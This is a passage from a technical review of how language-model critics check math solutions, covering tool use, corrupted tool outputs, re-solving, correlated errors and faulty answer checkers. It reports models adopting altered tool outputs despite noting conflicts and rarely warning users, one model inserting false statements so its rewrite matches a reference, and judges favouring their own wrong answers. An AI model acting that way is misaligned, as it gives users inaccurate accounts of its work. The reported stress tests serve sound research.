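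Self-Refine did better than both versions of ProgCo on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it has no tools. Much of these methods' benefit for models that answer quickly may therefore come from the extra reasoning. When Zou and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its first answers were right 88.8 percent of the time, twice as often as without it. AMTFV raised this to 89.4 percent, one more problem out of 170, and every other method they tried lowered accuracy.

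The gains were concentrated in cases where the critic made at least two tool requests, and were small where it made one or none. Zou and colleagues use the number of requests to measure how complex a check is. But the critic also makes more requests on harder problems, which leave more wrong answers to repair, so the pattern does not prove that the extra requests caused the gains.

### Judging tool calls without running them

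Some tools are too slow to run at every step. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked on questions in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science, where one call to a remote service can take minutes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model to judge solutions that contain tool calls. The model runs nothing itself, but reads the code and recorded output of each call and judges whether the solver chose the right tool, called it correctly and used the result properly.

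On a set of questions about molecules and proteins, the untrained base model correctly judged 51 percent of the steps with tool calls in 0.7 seconds. When allowed to run code, the same model reached 86 percent (the paper also gives 81) but took an average of 283 seconds, most of it spent waiting for outside services. Sci-PRM, which is trained but runs no tools, reached 76 percent in 0.8 seconds, a gain of 25 points over the base model, compared with 30 to 35 from running code.

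Tools had a much bigger effect here than in the mathematical experiments, probably because some of these tools search protein databases for facts that a model cannot work out for itself. A model can usually do school-level multiplication on its own, so it gains less from a calculator.

Every model in the study was worse at judging steps with tool calls than ordinary steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had an F1 of 0.83 on ordinary steps and 0.53 on steps with tool calls. Sci-PRM had 0.83 and 0.56, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched Sci-PRM on tool calls without special training. Checking code by reading it seems to have the same weakness as checking arithmetic by reading it.

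The training labels are also unreliable indicators of calculation errors. The researchers labelled a step correct if its code ran without failing and most of several attempts to continue from that step reached the right answer. A step with a calculation error can pass this test if the model later recovers without mentioning the error, as the reasoning models of Phan and colleagues often did.

### When the model does not run the check

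Zhang and colleagues counted how many programs their critic ran before each verdict. The median was one for right verdicts and zero for wrong ones, so the critic ran no code before at least half of its wrong verdicts. Code might not have helped in all of these cases, since there may be little to calculate in a solution with a gap in its logic.

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, October 2026) compared compulsory checking with optional checking. Its agents solved problems and did not judge other solutions, but like critics, they had to decide whether to verify a result that looked plausible. The 31 problems covered arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory. The agents ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, and were given calculation tools and told to use them instead of working by hand.

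In half of the trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a wrong value. One task was to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3, which gives 104/3, but the tool returned 156/5. Without a checking procedure, Haiku reported 156/5 as its answer.

The researchers tested four conditions, one of which had no checking procedure. In another, the system intercepted the agent's first answer and told the agent to check its reasoning, tool use and answer before submitting again. Checking was optional in the other two. In one, the agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, and in the other, it could call a tool that checks a result by a different mathematical method, such as substituting a root into the equation. The table shows accuracy in trials where a tool returned a wrong result, and how often the agents checked in any way, including by recalculating on their own. The last column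 combines both models.

| Condition | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Trials with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking procedure | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) | – |
| Compulsory second look | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) | 50 of 55 |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) | 37 of 54 |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) | 41 of 55 |

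With no checking procedure, both models solved every graded problem when there were no false results, but false results reduced their solve rates to 72.4 and 81.5 percent. The compulsory second look restored the rate to 100 percent, while the optional checks left it near 80.

In the two conditions where checking was optional, the agents were right in 76 of the 78 trials in which they checked and in 12 of the 31 in which they did not. They called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and the checking tool in only 19 of 55. In the other trials, they checked in their own way or not at all.

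This comparison makes the optional checks look somewhat better than they are, because an agent may check when a result already looks odd, and odd results are the easiest to correct. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge this and suggest forcing the agents to use the optional procedures every time, which would measure how good those procedures are. They did not run that test, so their data don't show that a second look by the same model is a better check than a fresh reviewer.

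In one trial, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The total is 7,240, which is 19 × 381 + 1, so the remainder is 1, but the tool returned 0. With the optional reviewer available, Sonnet correctly wrote 7,240 but accepted the tool's remainder of 0 and submitted it. After the compulsory prompt, it did the division and found the error.

Requiring the models to look at the tool results did little harm. When those results were correct, each model wrongly challenged a result in one of 31 trials, and neither lost accuracy overall.

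The perfect scores come from a small test, however. With 27 of 27 answers right, the true rate could be as low as 87 percent. The difference between no checking and compulsory checking is statistically significant for Haiku (p = 0.008) but not for Sonnet (p = 0.06). The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool, so an agent told to look again could work out the right answer. On a calculation that needs software, the agent might have no independent way to notice the error.

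The fault also disappeared after one call, whereas a program with a bug would return the same wrong number again. In 11 of the 55 trials with a compulsory look, the agent repeated the same call and received the correct value. In another 39 it made a different call, to tools that were now working.

Requiring a second check is a weaker rule than requiring recomputation. The prompt only asked the agents to check, and in 5 of the 55 trials they made no further tool call. One general prompt was enough for problems with one or two calculations, but a critic checking a long proof could follow it by recomputing one line and reading the rest. Zhang and colleagues' procedure makes the model consider the steps one at a time but still lets it decide whether to compute. A stricter system could reject any verdict until the critic has run code for every line that contains a calculation. The agent that Gao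 and colleagues used for physics problems came close, writing SymPy scripts for most steps.

### When the model accepts a wrong output

Standard software rarely gets a simple calculation wrong. A critic is more likely to receive a wrong number because it wrote a faulty program, translated the formula incorrectly, or got a garbled report from another agent, as may have happened in the MATH-VF example. The wrong number looks like any other tool result, so the critic has to notice that it cannot be right.

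In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to notice that a tool's output is wrong. They tested 14 models with three tools, including a code executor. The 300 problems for the code executor asked for the value of an expression to three decimal places, with 50 problems each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. After every successful run, a hidden program altered all the numbers in the output. In the milder condition, it multiplied or divided them by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems it also reversed their sign. In the harsher condition, the factor ranged from about 2 to 101.

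On average, the models gave the altered number as their final answer in 35.5 percent of cases in the milder condition and 24.5 percent in the harsher one. Without the tool, they solved 85.3 percent of the problems on average, yet even on problems they could solve alone, they adopted the wrong number 33.5 percent of the time. On word problems with large numbers, a subset of the models adopted 21.5 percent of the wrong outputs.

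In the milder condition, Meta's Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9 percent of the wrong outputs and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8 percent and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano 60.4 percent. The OpenAI models did this even though both solved about 93 percent of the problems without the tool. The models adopted wrong outputs more often when the sign was correct than when it was reversed, which fits the 2024 study of broken calculators by Sun and colleagues, where GPT-4 noticed wrong signs most often.

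Some models noted the conflict in their reasoning and still gave the wrong number. Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen models in the cases where the models adopted an altered output. The models had mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 percent of these cases, and had written down the correct value in 73 and 64 percent. Across the web-search and code experiments, only 4.2 percent of the answers that contained altered content warned the user. A critic that behaved this way would recompute the right value and then discard it.

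Six of the models adopted 40.2 percent of the altered numbers when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same numbers and 3.8 percent when the prompt included them as background material. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source of the numbers is not the only possible explanation. Still, the result suggests presenting a tool's output to a critic as a claim to examine. In the study by Sun and colleagues, too, models did much better when they had to judge a calculator's output than when they had to use it.

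Yang and colleagues also tried adding three different instructions to the prompt for these six models. The first was to compare tool results with the model's own knowledge and the conditions of the task, the second to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to report any conflict to the user. With the original prompt, the models adopted 40.2 percent of the altered numbers from the code executor. The instruction to compare lowered this to 31.2 percent, the instruction to verify to 30.4 percent, and the instruction to report to 38.6 percent. None of the instructions reduced accuracy when the tool worked properly, and accuracy in that case stayed above 99 percent.

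Yang and colleagues recommend the instruction to verify because, across all three tools, it reduced errors without making the models reject good results. Here, though, the tool's output was wrong after every run, so repeating a calculation produced another wrong number. That may be why the models still adopted about three in ten of the altered outputs, while the agents in Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's experiment, whose tools failed only once, recovered every time they had to look again.

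## Solving the problem again and comparing answers

Re-solving starts from the question alone, without the given solution or any tool output used in it. If a tool was broken, rerunning it would repeat the wrong number, and re-solving avoids this. The critic or a short program then compares the two answers. The comparison has to treat 6.5 and 13/2 as the same answer, which a computer algebra system can do.

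Such a check involves several choices. The critic can work with the given solution in view, which takes only one prompt, or without it. It can redo a single step or the whole problem. It can be the model that wrote the solution or a different one, and it can use the original method or another. The designer also has to decide what happens when the answers differ. The option that takes less work usually makes the second attempt more likely to repeat the error in the first.

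### Hiding the given solution

Researchers who use models to grade answers call them judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers, including answers to ten mathematics questions. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 judgements, although it could solve such questions when asked them directly. Telling it to solve the question before judging reduced the failures to 6, but the chatbots' answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 often made exactly the same mistakes as the chatbots in its own working. The researchers reduced the failures to 3 by having GPT-4 answer the question in a separate call and adding that answer to the judging prompt as a reference.

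With only 20 judgements, the difference between 6 and 3 could be chance, but the drop from 14 is large. The copied mistakes resemble the later case of R1-32B, which double-checked a sum with the wrong result in its context and got the same wrong result.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this idea on 11 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models judged whether answers from three weaker models were right. In the baseline, the judge reasoned step by step about the answer. In the other condition, the judge first answered the question itself in a separate call, and the judging prompt included that answer as the reference.

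In the baseline, whether a judge solved a question correctly only weakly predicted whether it judged an answer to that question correctly. The correlation, controlling for whether the given answer was right, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. Adding the judge's own answer raised the correlation by 0.35 on average, and from 0.09 to 0.45 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K.

Some of this increase follows from the method. A judge that only compared the given answer with its own would be right whenever its own answer was right. When its own answer was wrong, it would reject every correct answer and accept any wrong answer that matched its own. So re-solving can make a weak solver a worse judge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, the method beat the baseline only for judges that could correctly answer more than half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues do not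 expect this threshold to hold for other datasets.

A wrong reference solution can badly mislead even a strong judge. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. With a correct solution or none, their marks were off by an average of 4 to 12 percent of the available marks, compared with 29 to 60 percent when they were given a deliberately false solution. In many of these cases, a model gave a correct answer almost no marks because the answer differed from the false solution. The models relied too heavily on the reference to check it, so a critic that uses its own answer as the reference also needs some way to check that answer.

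In any setup, a fixed program should start the second attempt, because the agents that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested rarely asked for a fresh review when it was optional.

### Redoing a single step

A critic can also hide one step of a solution at a time and redo it. *SelfCheck* (2023) checks each step in four stages, each with its own prompt. The model first states the goal of the step, then collects the information the step needs from the question and the earlier steps. Using only that information, it redoes the step, and then it compares the new result with the original.

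For step 2 of the faulty plot solution, the target is to expand (x + 3)(2x − 5), and the only information needed is the product from step 1. The model gets 2x² + x − 15, which does not match the solution's 2x² − x − 15. For step 3, the collected information includes the wrong expansion from step 2, so the model subtracts 13 and gets the same equation as the solution. Step 3 correctly passes because it follows from step 2. The method therefore identifies the step where the error occurred, which comparing final answers cannot do.

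The researchers chose this design because training text contains much less checking than solving, so regenerating a step turns the check into a task models are better trained for. They also hoped that errors in the check would be less correlated with errors in the original solution. But the same model receives the same inputs, so it may well make the same mistake twice. Checking a solution this way also takes less computation than re-solving the problem only when the solution has few steps, because the critic has to go through all four stages for each step.

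### Finding the wrong step

A critic that re-solves the whole problem and gets a different answer still has to find the error, which is hard even with a correct solution to compare against. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in incorrect solutions from two sets. The first set has 1,002 solutions to school problems from GSM8K, averaging 6 steps. The second has 2,077 solutions to harder problems from MATH, averaging 13 steps.

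The plot problem shows why a correct solution may not help much. Suppose the reference calls the shorter side w. Then the longer side is (w + 11)/2, the equation is w² + 11w − 26 = 0, and w = 2 gives a longer side of 6.5 m. No line of this solution matches 2x² − x − 15, so the critic can detect that 7 m is wrong but still has to find where the other solution went wrong.

To remedy this, Srivatsa and colleagues propose an intermediate solution. The model receives the reference and the student's solution, and rewrites the student's solution with as few changes as possible, keeping its method and order. For the plot problem, the rewritten version would still start from (x + 3)(2x − 5) = 13, and its next line would be 2x² + x − 15. The model then compares this version with the student's original, and the two now first differ at step 2.

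The table gives the percentage of solutions in which each model named the first wrong step.

| Model | School, no reference | School, reference | School, corrected version | Harder, no reference | Harder, reference | Harder, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
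| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Guessing would find 18.3 percent of the errors in the school problems and 9.5 percent in the harder ones. The reference helped most of the models, and the corrected version usually helped them more, especially the weakest Llama model. The best result on the harder problems was still only 51.1 percent, even though the model had seen a complete correct solution.

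Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in solving mathematics, did worse with the corrected version than with no help. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the first error in place and added false statements further down so that the last line matched the reference, even though it could solve the same step correctly on its own. When the researchers checked 90 rewritten solutions by hand, they found that most models had rewritten more than 93 percent correctly, but Qwen2.5-Math only about 70 percent.

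*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that a model's ability to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether it could find the error in someone else's solution. A tutor based on GPT-4 solved some problems correctly but named the wrong step as the first error. On other problems its own answer was wrong, yet it correctly judged that the solution it was given had no errors. It cannot have made those judgements by comparing answers, because its answers differed from the ones in the solutions.

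A critic in ordinary use has no reference solution, so it would have to rewrite the given solution to fit its own answer. If its own answer is wrong, it may put an error into a correct solution and then report the step it changed. It is safer to treat the differing answer only as a signal that something is wrong, and then recompute each step with software. This would find the slip in step 2 of the plot solution. If every calculation passes, the error is more likely to be in the setup or in the critic's own answer.

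Re-solving also misses errors that leave the final answer unchanged. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 model-written solutions that reached the correct answer despite an error in the reasoning, so a second solver would have agreed with all of them. Seven contained numerical or algebraic errors that did not affect the result the question asked for. Eight had errors in an abandoned attempt or errors that the model later repaired, seven had errors in side remarks, and only two reached the right answer by a faulty argument.

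### What agreement is worth

When the answers agree, most users will accept the solution. How safe this is depends on how often both solvers make the same mistake. Suppose two solvers each get 90 percent of 1,000 problems right, so the first is wrong on 100.

In the best case, the second solver's failures are independent of the first's. The second solver is then right on 90 percent of the 900 problems that the first solved, which is 810, and wrong on 10 percent of the 100 that the first failed, which is 10. If two wrong answers to the same problem match one time in ten, the solvers agree on a wrong answer to one problem. They agree on 811 problems in total, so 1 in 811 agreed answers is wrong, or about 0.12 percent.

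Now suppose the second solver repeats the first solver's error in 75 of the 100 failures, corrects it in 10, and gives a different wrong answer in 15. It is still right on 900 problems overall, including the 10 it corrected, so both solvers are right on 890. They agree on 890 + 75 = 965 problems, and 75 of those shared answers, about 7.8 percent, are wrong.

| Out of 1,000 problems | Independent failures | Repeated failures |
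|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 890 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 75 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9 | 15 |
| Only one right | 180 | 20 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.12% | 7.8% |

Without any check, 10 percent of the first solver's answers are wrong. The independent solver disagrees with 99 of the 100 wrong answers, so the error rate among the answers it confirms is about 80 times lower. The solver that repeats errors disagrees with only 25 of the wrong answers, so the error rate among the answers it confirms is hardly lower than 10 percent.

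The less useful solver looks better to someone who sees only the comparisons. It agrees with the first solver on 96.5 percent of the problems and disputes 10 of the 900 correct answers, while the independent solver agrees on 81.1 percent and disputes 90 of the correct answers. A high rate of agreement can mean that the solutions are good or that the solvers make the same mistakes, and a reader cannot tell which from the rate alone.

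The same calculation works for other numbers. Let e be the error rate of each solver, q the chance that the second solver fails on a problem that the first has failed, and c the chance that their answers then coincide. They agree on a wrong answer with probability eqc, and they are both right with probability 1 − 2e + eq. So the share of agreed answers that are wrong is

eqc / (1 − 2e + eq + eqc).

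In the independent case, e, q and c are all 0.1. In the other case, q is 0.9 and c is 75/90, or about 0.83. Changing either q or c alone to 0.1 lowers the share to about 1.0 percent. A second solver can therefore be useful even if it fails on the same problems as the first, as long as its wrong answers are different.

### How often solvers fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software safer is to have several teams write the same program and combine the outputs by voting, on the assumption that the programs' faults are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote separately from the same specification. The programs used radar data to determine whether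 to launch an interceptor missile.

Each program was right on more than 99 percent of a million test inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. This was far more than independent failures would produce, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level. One of the shared faults was numerical. Several programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. The experiment measures how often programs fail together, which corresponds to q.

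For language models, the closest match to the second calculation is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied six small open models that answer questions about medical images. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, the same model answered the question again in a fresh context, with its first answer hidden. Of the new answers, 8.3 percent were correct, 75.7 percent repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and 16.0 percent were wrong in a different way or unclear. So q was about 0.92 and c about 0.83.

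In the main comparison, models accepted between 83 and 95 percent of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, when they solved the problem again, and between 68 and 76 percent when they were simply asked whether the answer was correct. Hiding the answer did not help because the models had misread the image or lacked the medical knowledge, and the same problems recurred on the second attempt.

These questions are not mathematics, and an arithmetic slip may be more random than a misreading of an X-ray. The best mathematical equivalent is *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Models answered each problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers to a problem, three of them 12 and two of them 15, then four of the ten possible pairs match, so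 the chance is 0.4. The chance of a match is c for a model that re-solves its own problems.

The study used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. AMC, like AIME, is an American school competition.

| Problems | Model | Chance that wrong answers coincide, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
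| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Wrong answers matched less often than in the medical study, but in most rows more often than the one time in ten assumed in the independent case. They matched more often when the model reasoned at length, in all six comparisons here and in four more on multiple-choice questions. Both conditions use the same model, so differences in training cannot explain this. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both conditions produced at least two wrong answers. The 0.59 for AMC is the least reliable figure, because only seven problems qualified for that comparison.

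Reasoning models also make fewer errors, so their higher c doesn't make them worse solvers. But a user who relies on agreement between two attempts should expect the remaining errors to be more consistent. The formula also needs q, the share of the first attempt's failures on which the second attempt fails too, and Althoubi doesn't report it. With an error rate of 10 percent and c at 0.5, 2.9 percent of agreed answers would be wrong if q were 0.5, and 4.8 percent if q were 0.9. Both figures are far above 0.12 percent.

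### Another method or another model

Using a different method might help a model avoid repeating its first mistake. *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) trained a single model to solve geometry problems in four formats, including a formal program and reasoning in words. When two formats both gave a wrong answer, the answers matched in 34 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the size of the model. The rate was similar for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500 without extended reasoning, where the method did not change. The problems and models differ too much for a close comparison, but a new format alone does not seem to make the errors independent. Using all four formats helped more, since all of them gave the same wrong answer on only 2.5 to 4.9 percent of the problems.

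The more common remedy is to use a different model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) solve each problem once without seeing one another's work. All four agreed on the same wrong answer on 0.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500, 1.4 percent in GSM8K and 4.0 percent in OlympiadBench. This never happened on 60 AIME problems, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of a few percent. Errors in a benchmark's answer key would also make matching correct answers look like shared mistakes, which may explain why the rate was higher on GSM8K, whose problems are easy, than on MATH-500.

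Liu also derives a formula for how often this should happen. Let a be the average accuracy of the models, ρ the correlation between their failures, and s the chance that a model that fails gives the most popular wrong answer. With M models and k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that they all give that wrong answer is

s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

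The product of the fractions is the probability that all M models fail. For four models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with ρ = 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.775, or about 3 percent. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.01 percent. Each fraction is larger than the one before because, for example, a fourth model will probably fail on a problem that three models have already failed. Most of the protection against a unanimous wrong answer therefore comes from s. With s = 0.5, the chance of a unanimous wrong answer falls from 3 percent to 0.19 percent. If the models always made the same mistake, it would stay at 3 percent.

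On average, the formula's predictions were within about one percentage point of the measured rates. Its largest error was on the hard problems in OlympiadBench, where it predicted 2.2 percent and the measured rate was 4.0 percent.

Outside mathematics, solving a problem again with a different model offers less protection against errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company did so only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also tended to agree more often on wrong answers.

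*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar for rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Across 105 pairs of models, errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65, and models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others. These questions depend on facts and guesses that the models probably learned from similar text. In school and competition mathematics, a model has to calculate its answer and can reach many different wrong numbers. This would explain why Liu's four models rarely agreed on a wrong answer in mathematics but did so on 14.3 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which have at most ten options.

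Another reason not to let a model judge its own work is that it may favor its own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues had six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

### When the answers differ

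A second answer that differs from the first doesn't show which is right. In the independent case above, the solvers disagree on 189 of the 1,000 problems, and each is right on 90 of these, so rejecting the given solution whenever the answers differ would be wrong in almost half of those cases. The simplest alternative is to solve the problem several more times and take the most common answer, which the literature calls self-consistency.

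A vote can only remove errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In Althoubi's experiments, going from one attempt to eight removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, for models with and without extended reasoning. Giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident was not reliably better than a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

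Liu compared such a vote with other ways to choose among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the most common answer was right on 36.7 percent. When Qwen3-235B scored the solutions itself, the best-scored one was right on 30.0 percent. The answer that most of the panel's four models had reached independently was right on 56.7 percent, the maximum possible with those 12 solutions. On OlympiadBench, the three methods got 65.4, 62.2 and 72.6 percent, and the maximum was 79.1. The panel beat the vote by only six problems on the AIME, but it also beat the vote on each of the other four mathematical benchmarks. Liu attributes this to different models tending to give different wrong answers, and supports the explanation with comparisons between panels of equal size and accuracy.

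Another option is to run a careful check only when the answers differ. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote problems for one another and solved them. Whenever at least one solver's answer differed from the problem author's, a verifier based on GPT-5.4 read the problem, the author's answer, and the differing answers with their reasoning. It decided whether the problem had a single well-defined answer and, if so, which candidate was correct.

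To test the verifier, Xu and colleagues repeated its work on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where both models accepted the problem as valid, they chose the same answer 99.4 percent of the time, differing on only two problems. A check by hand showed that each model had been wrong once. Each model then made two more attempts, and taking the majority answer corrected both mistakes. The researchers checked only the two disputed cases by hand, so the 99.4 percent measures how often the verifiers agree, not how often they are right. The verifier also never looked at the 39 percent of valid problems on which every solver agreed with the author, so a mistake shared by all of them would have gone unnoticed.

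These verifiers saw both solvers' reasoning when they chose between the answers, and this may mislead a critic just as a single given solution can. Jin and colleagues propose a way to avoid this for medical images. When a fresh answer differs from the given one, the model first turns the difference into a question that would settle it, such as whether a shadow lies on the left or the right. A new copy of the model then answers that question from the image without seeing either answer. Finally, the model matches the observation to one of the two answers without knowing which one it originally accepted.

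Across the five datasets, this reduced the share of wrong answers that the models accepted from about 73 percent with ordinary checking to about 40 percent. The models also rejected more correct answers, so balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong answers) rose only from 55.5 to 61.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

A critic can often ask a much more precise question about mathematics than about an image. In the plot problem, it can settle the dispute by substituting each answer into the question and doing one multiplication, since only 6.5 m gives the required area. Where the answers can't be substituted, a critic can look for an earlier quantity on which the two solutions disagree and compute only that, using software and without seeing either result.

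## Errors that survive recomputation

A critic can recompute a solution, find that every result it checks matches, and still accept a wrong answer. This happens when the check tests something other than what the problem asks, tests the right thing too weakly, skips the faulty line, or starts from the same mistaken premise as the solution. It also happens when the checking program has a bug. The plot problem, which asks for the longer side of a rectangle of 13 square metres with sides x + 3 and 2x − 5, can illustrate most of these cases.

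### A correct calculation of the wrong quantity

Suppose a problem asks for the longer side, x + 3 metres. A solver sets up the right equation and finds x = 3.5, but reports 3.5 m instead of 6.5 m. The expansion, factorisation and root are all correct, and substituting 3.5 into the original equation confirms the root, since 6.5 × 2 = 13.

The critic can catch this error by checking whether the reported number is the quantity the question asks for. If one side of the plot is 3.5 m, the other is 13/3.5, or about 3.7 m, so 3.5 m cannot be the longer side. Re-solving the problem also catches the error if the second solver answers the question as asked.

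Comparing answers then requires taking the right number from each solution. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested answer checkers, programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. One deliberately faulty checker read only the first number in a response, so it would accept one that opens with the reference answer, 6.5 m, but ends with 3.5 m. It accepted about 100 of every 120 wrong answers to simple arithmetic tasks. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number accepted to 28. The open-source checker math-verify accepted all ten wrong responses in which the right value appeared somewhere in the prose. Ray attributes this to a different rule about what counts as an answer, not to a bug.

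### Roots that fit the equation but not the plot

The plot equation has a second root, x = −4. It gives sides of −1 m and −13 m, whose product is 13, so it passes a check against the stated area. The critic also has to test that both sides are positive, which is true only if x is greater than 2.5. Software can test this easily, but the inequality isn't in the problem, so someone has to add it from knowing what a plot of land is.

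A blanket rule against negative roots would not work. *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025) prints a human's and an AI system's answers on whether a solver should exclude the negative solution of a quadratic equation. Both say it depends on the context, and the human adds that some problems allow only negative solutions.

Language models do not reliably supply such unstated conditions. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, concludes that even the most advanced models ignore the flaw in 30 to 40 percent of word problems that make no sense. That figure is for absurd questions, and models may be better or worse at noticing absurd answers.

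Squaring both sides of an equation can introduce false roots. For example, squaring √(2x + 3) = x gives 2x + 3 = x², whose roots are 3 and −1, but at x = −1 the original equation has 1 on the left and −1 on the right. A critic that compared the roots of the two lines would call the squaring step an error, although squaring is a standard way to solve such an equation. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests whether models can check solutions step by step, uses a better rule, under which a step may add candidates if it keeps every true solution and the later working tests each candidate in the original equation. To apply this rule, a critic has to keep track of pending tests from one line to the next.

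### Rules that hold for only some values

The rule √(x²) = x holds at x = 3 and x = 7 but fails at x = −2, where the left side is 2. The correct rule is √(x²) = |x|. A solver who uses the false rule on √(x²) = 3 finds x = 3 and misses the root x = −3.

Substituting random numbers is a strong test for polynomials but a much weaker one for the false rule √(x²) = x, which holds at zero and at every positive number. A program that draws only positive values will always accept the rule. If half of the possible values are negative, five independent draws still miss the error with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

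Negative test values can also mislead the critic. If x is a length, √(x²) = x is a correct step, and a test at −2 raises a false alarm. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own checker. The critic therefore has to work out which values x can take and draw from all of them. SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x when a program declares x positive, but leaves the root unchanged without that declaration.

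More advanced work has the same problem. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of work with Anthropic's Claude, which wrote the proofs and the code while Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations and looked for errors. One verified formula split a sequence into two parts that were not polynomials. The next operation in the argument was defined only for polynomials, so the formula could not be used there even though it was correct. Padhi found this kind of error particularly hard to detect. In another case, a pattern held for five consecutive values and failed at the sixth.

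### Tolerances that are too wide

Suppose a solution gives 104 × 97 as 10,089 when the product is 10,088. A checker that accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the right one will pass it, because an error of 1 in 10,088 is slightly smaller than that.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found this fault in one of four answer checkers. The checker compares an answer with the reference first as text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01 percent, and finally as formulas in SymPy. Xin gave all four checkers 1,287 answers that were off by one, and the other three rejected them all. The checker with the tolerance rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16 percent is therefore little help in predicting how it will judge a particular answer, since the rate would be zero on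 a set of school problems with small numbers and 100 percent on a set with large ones.

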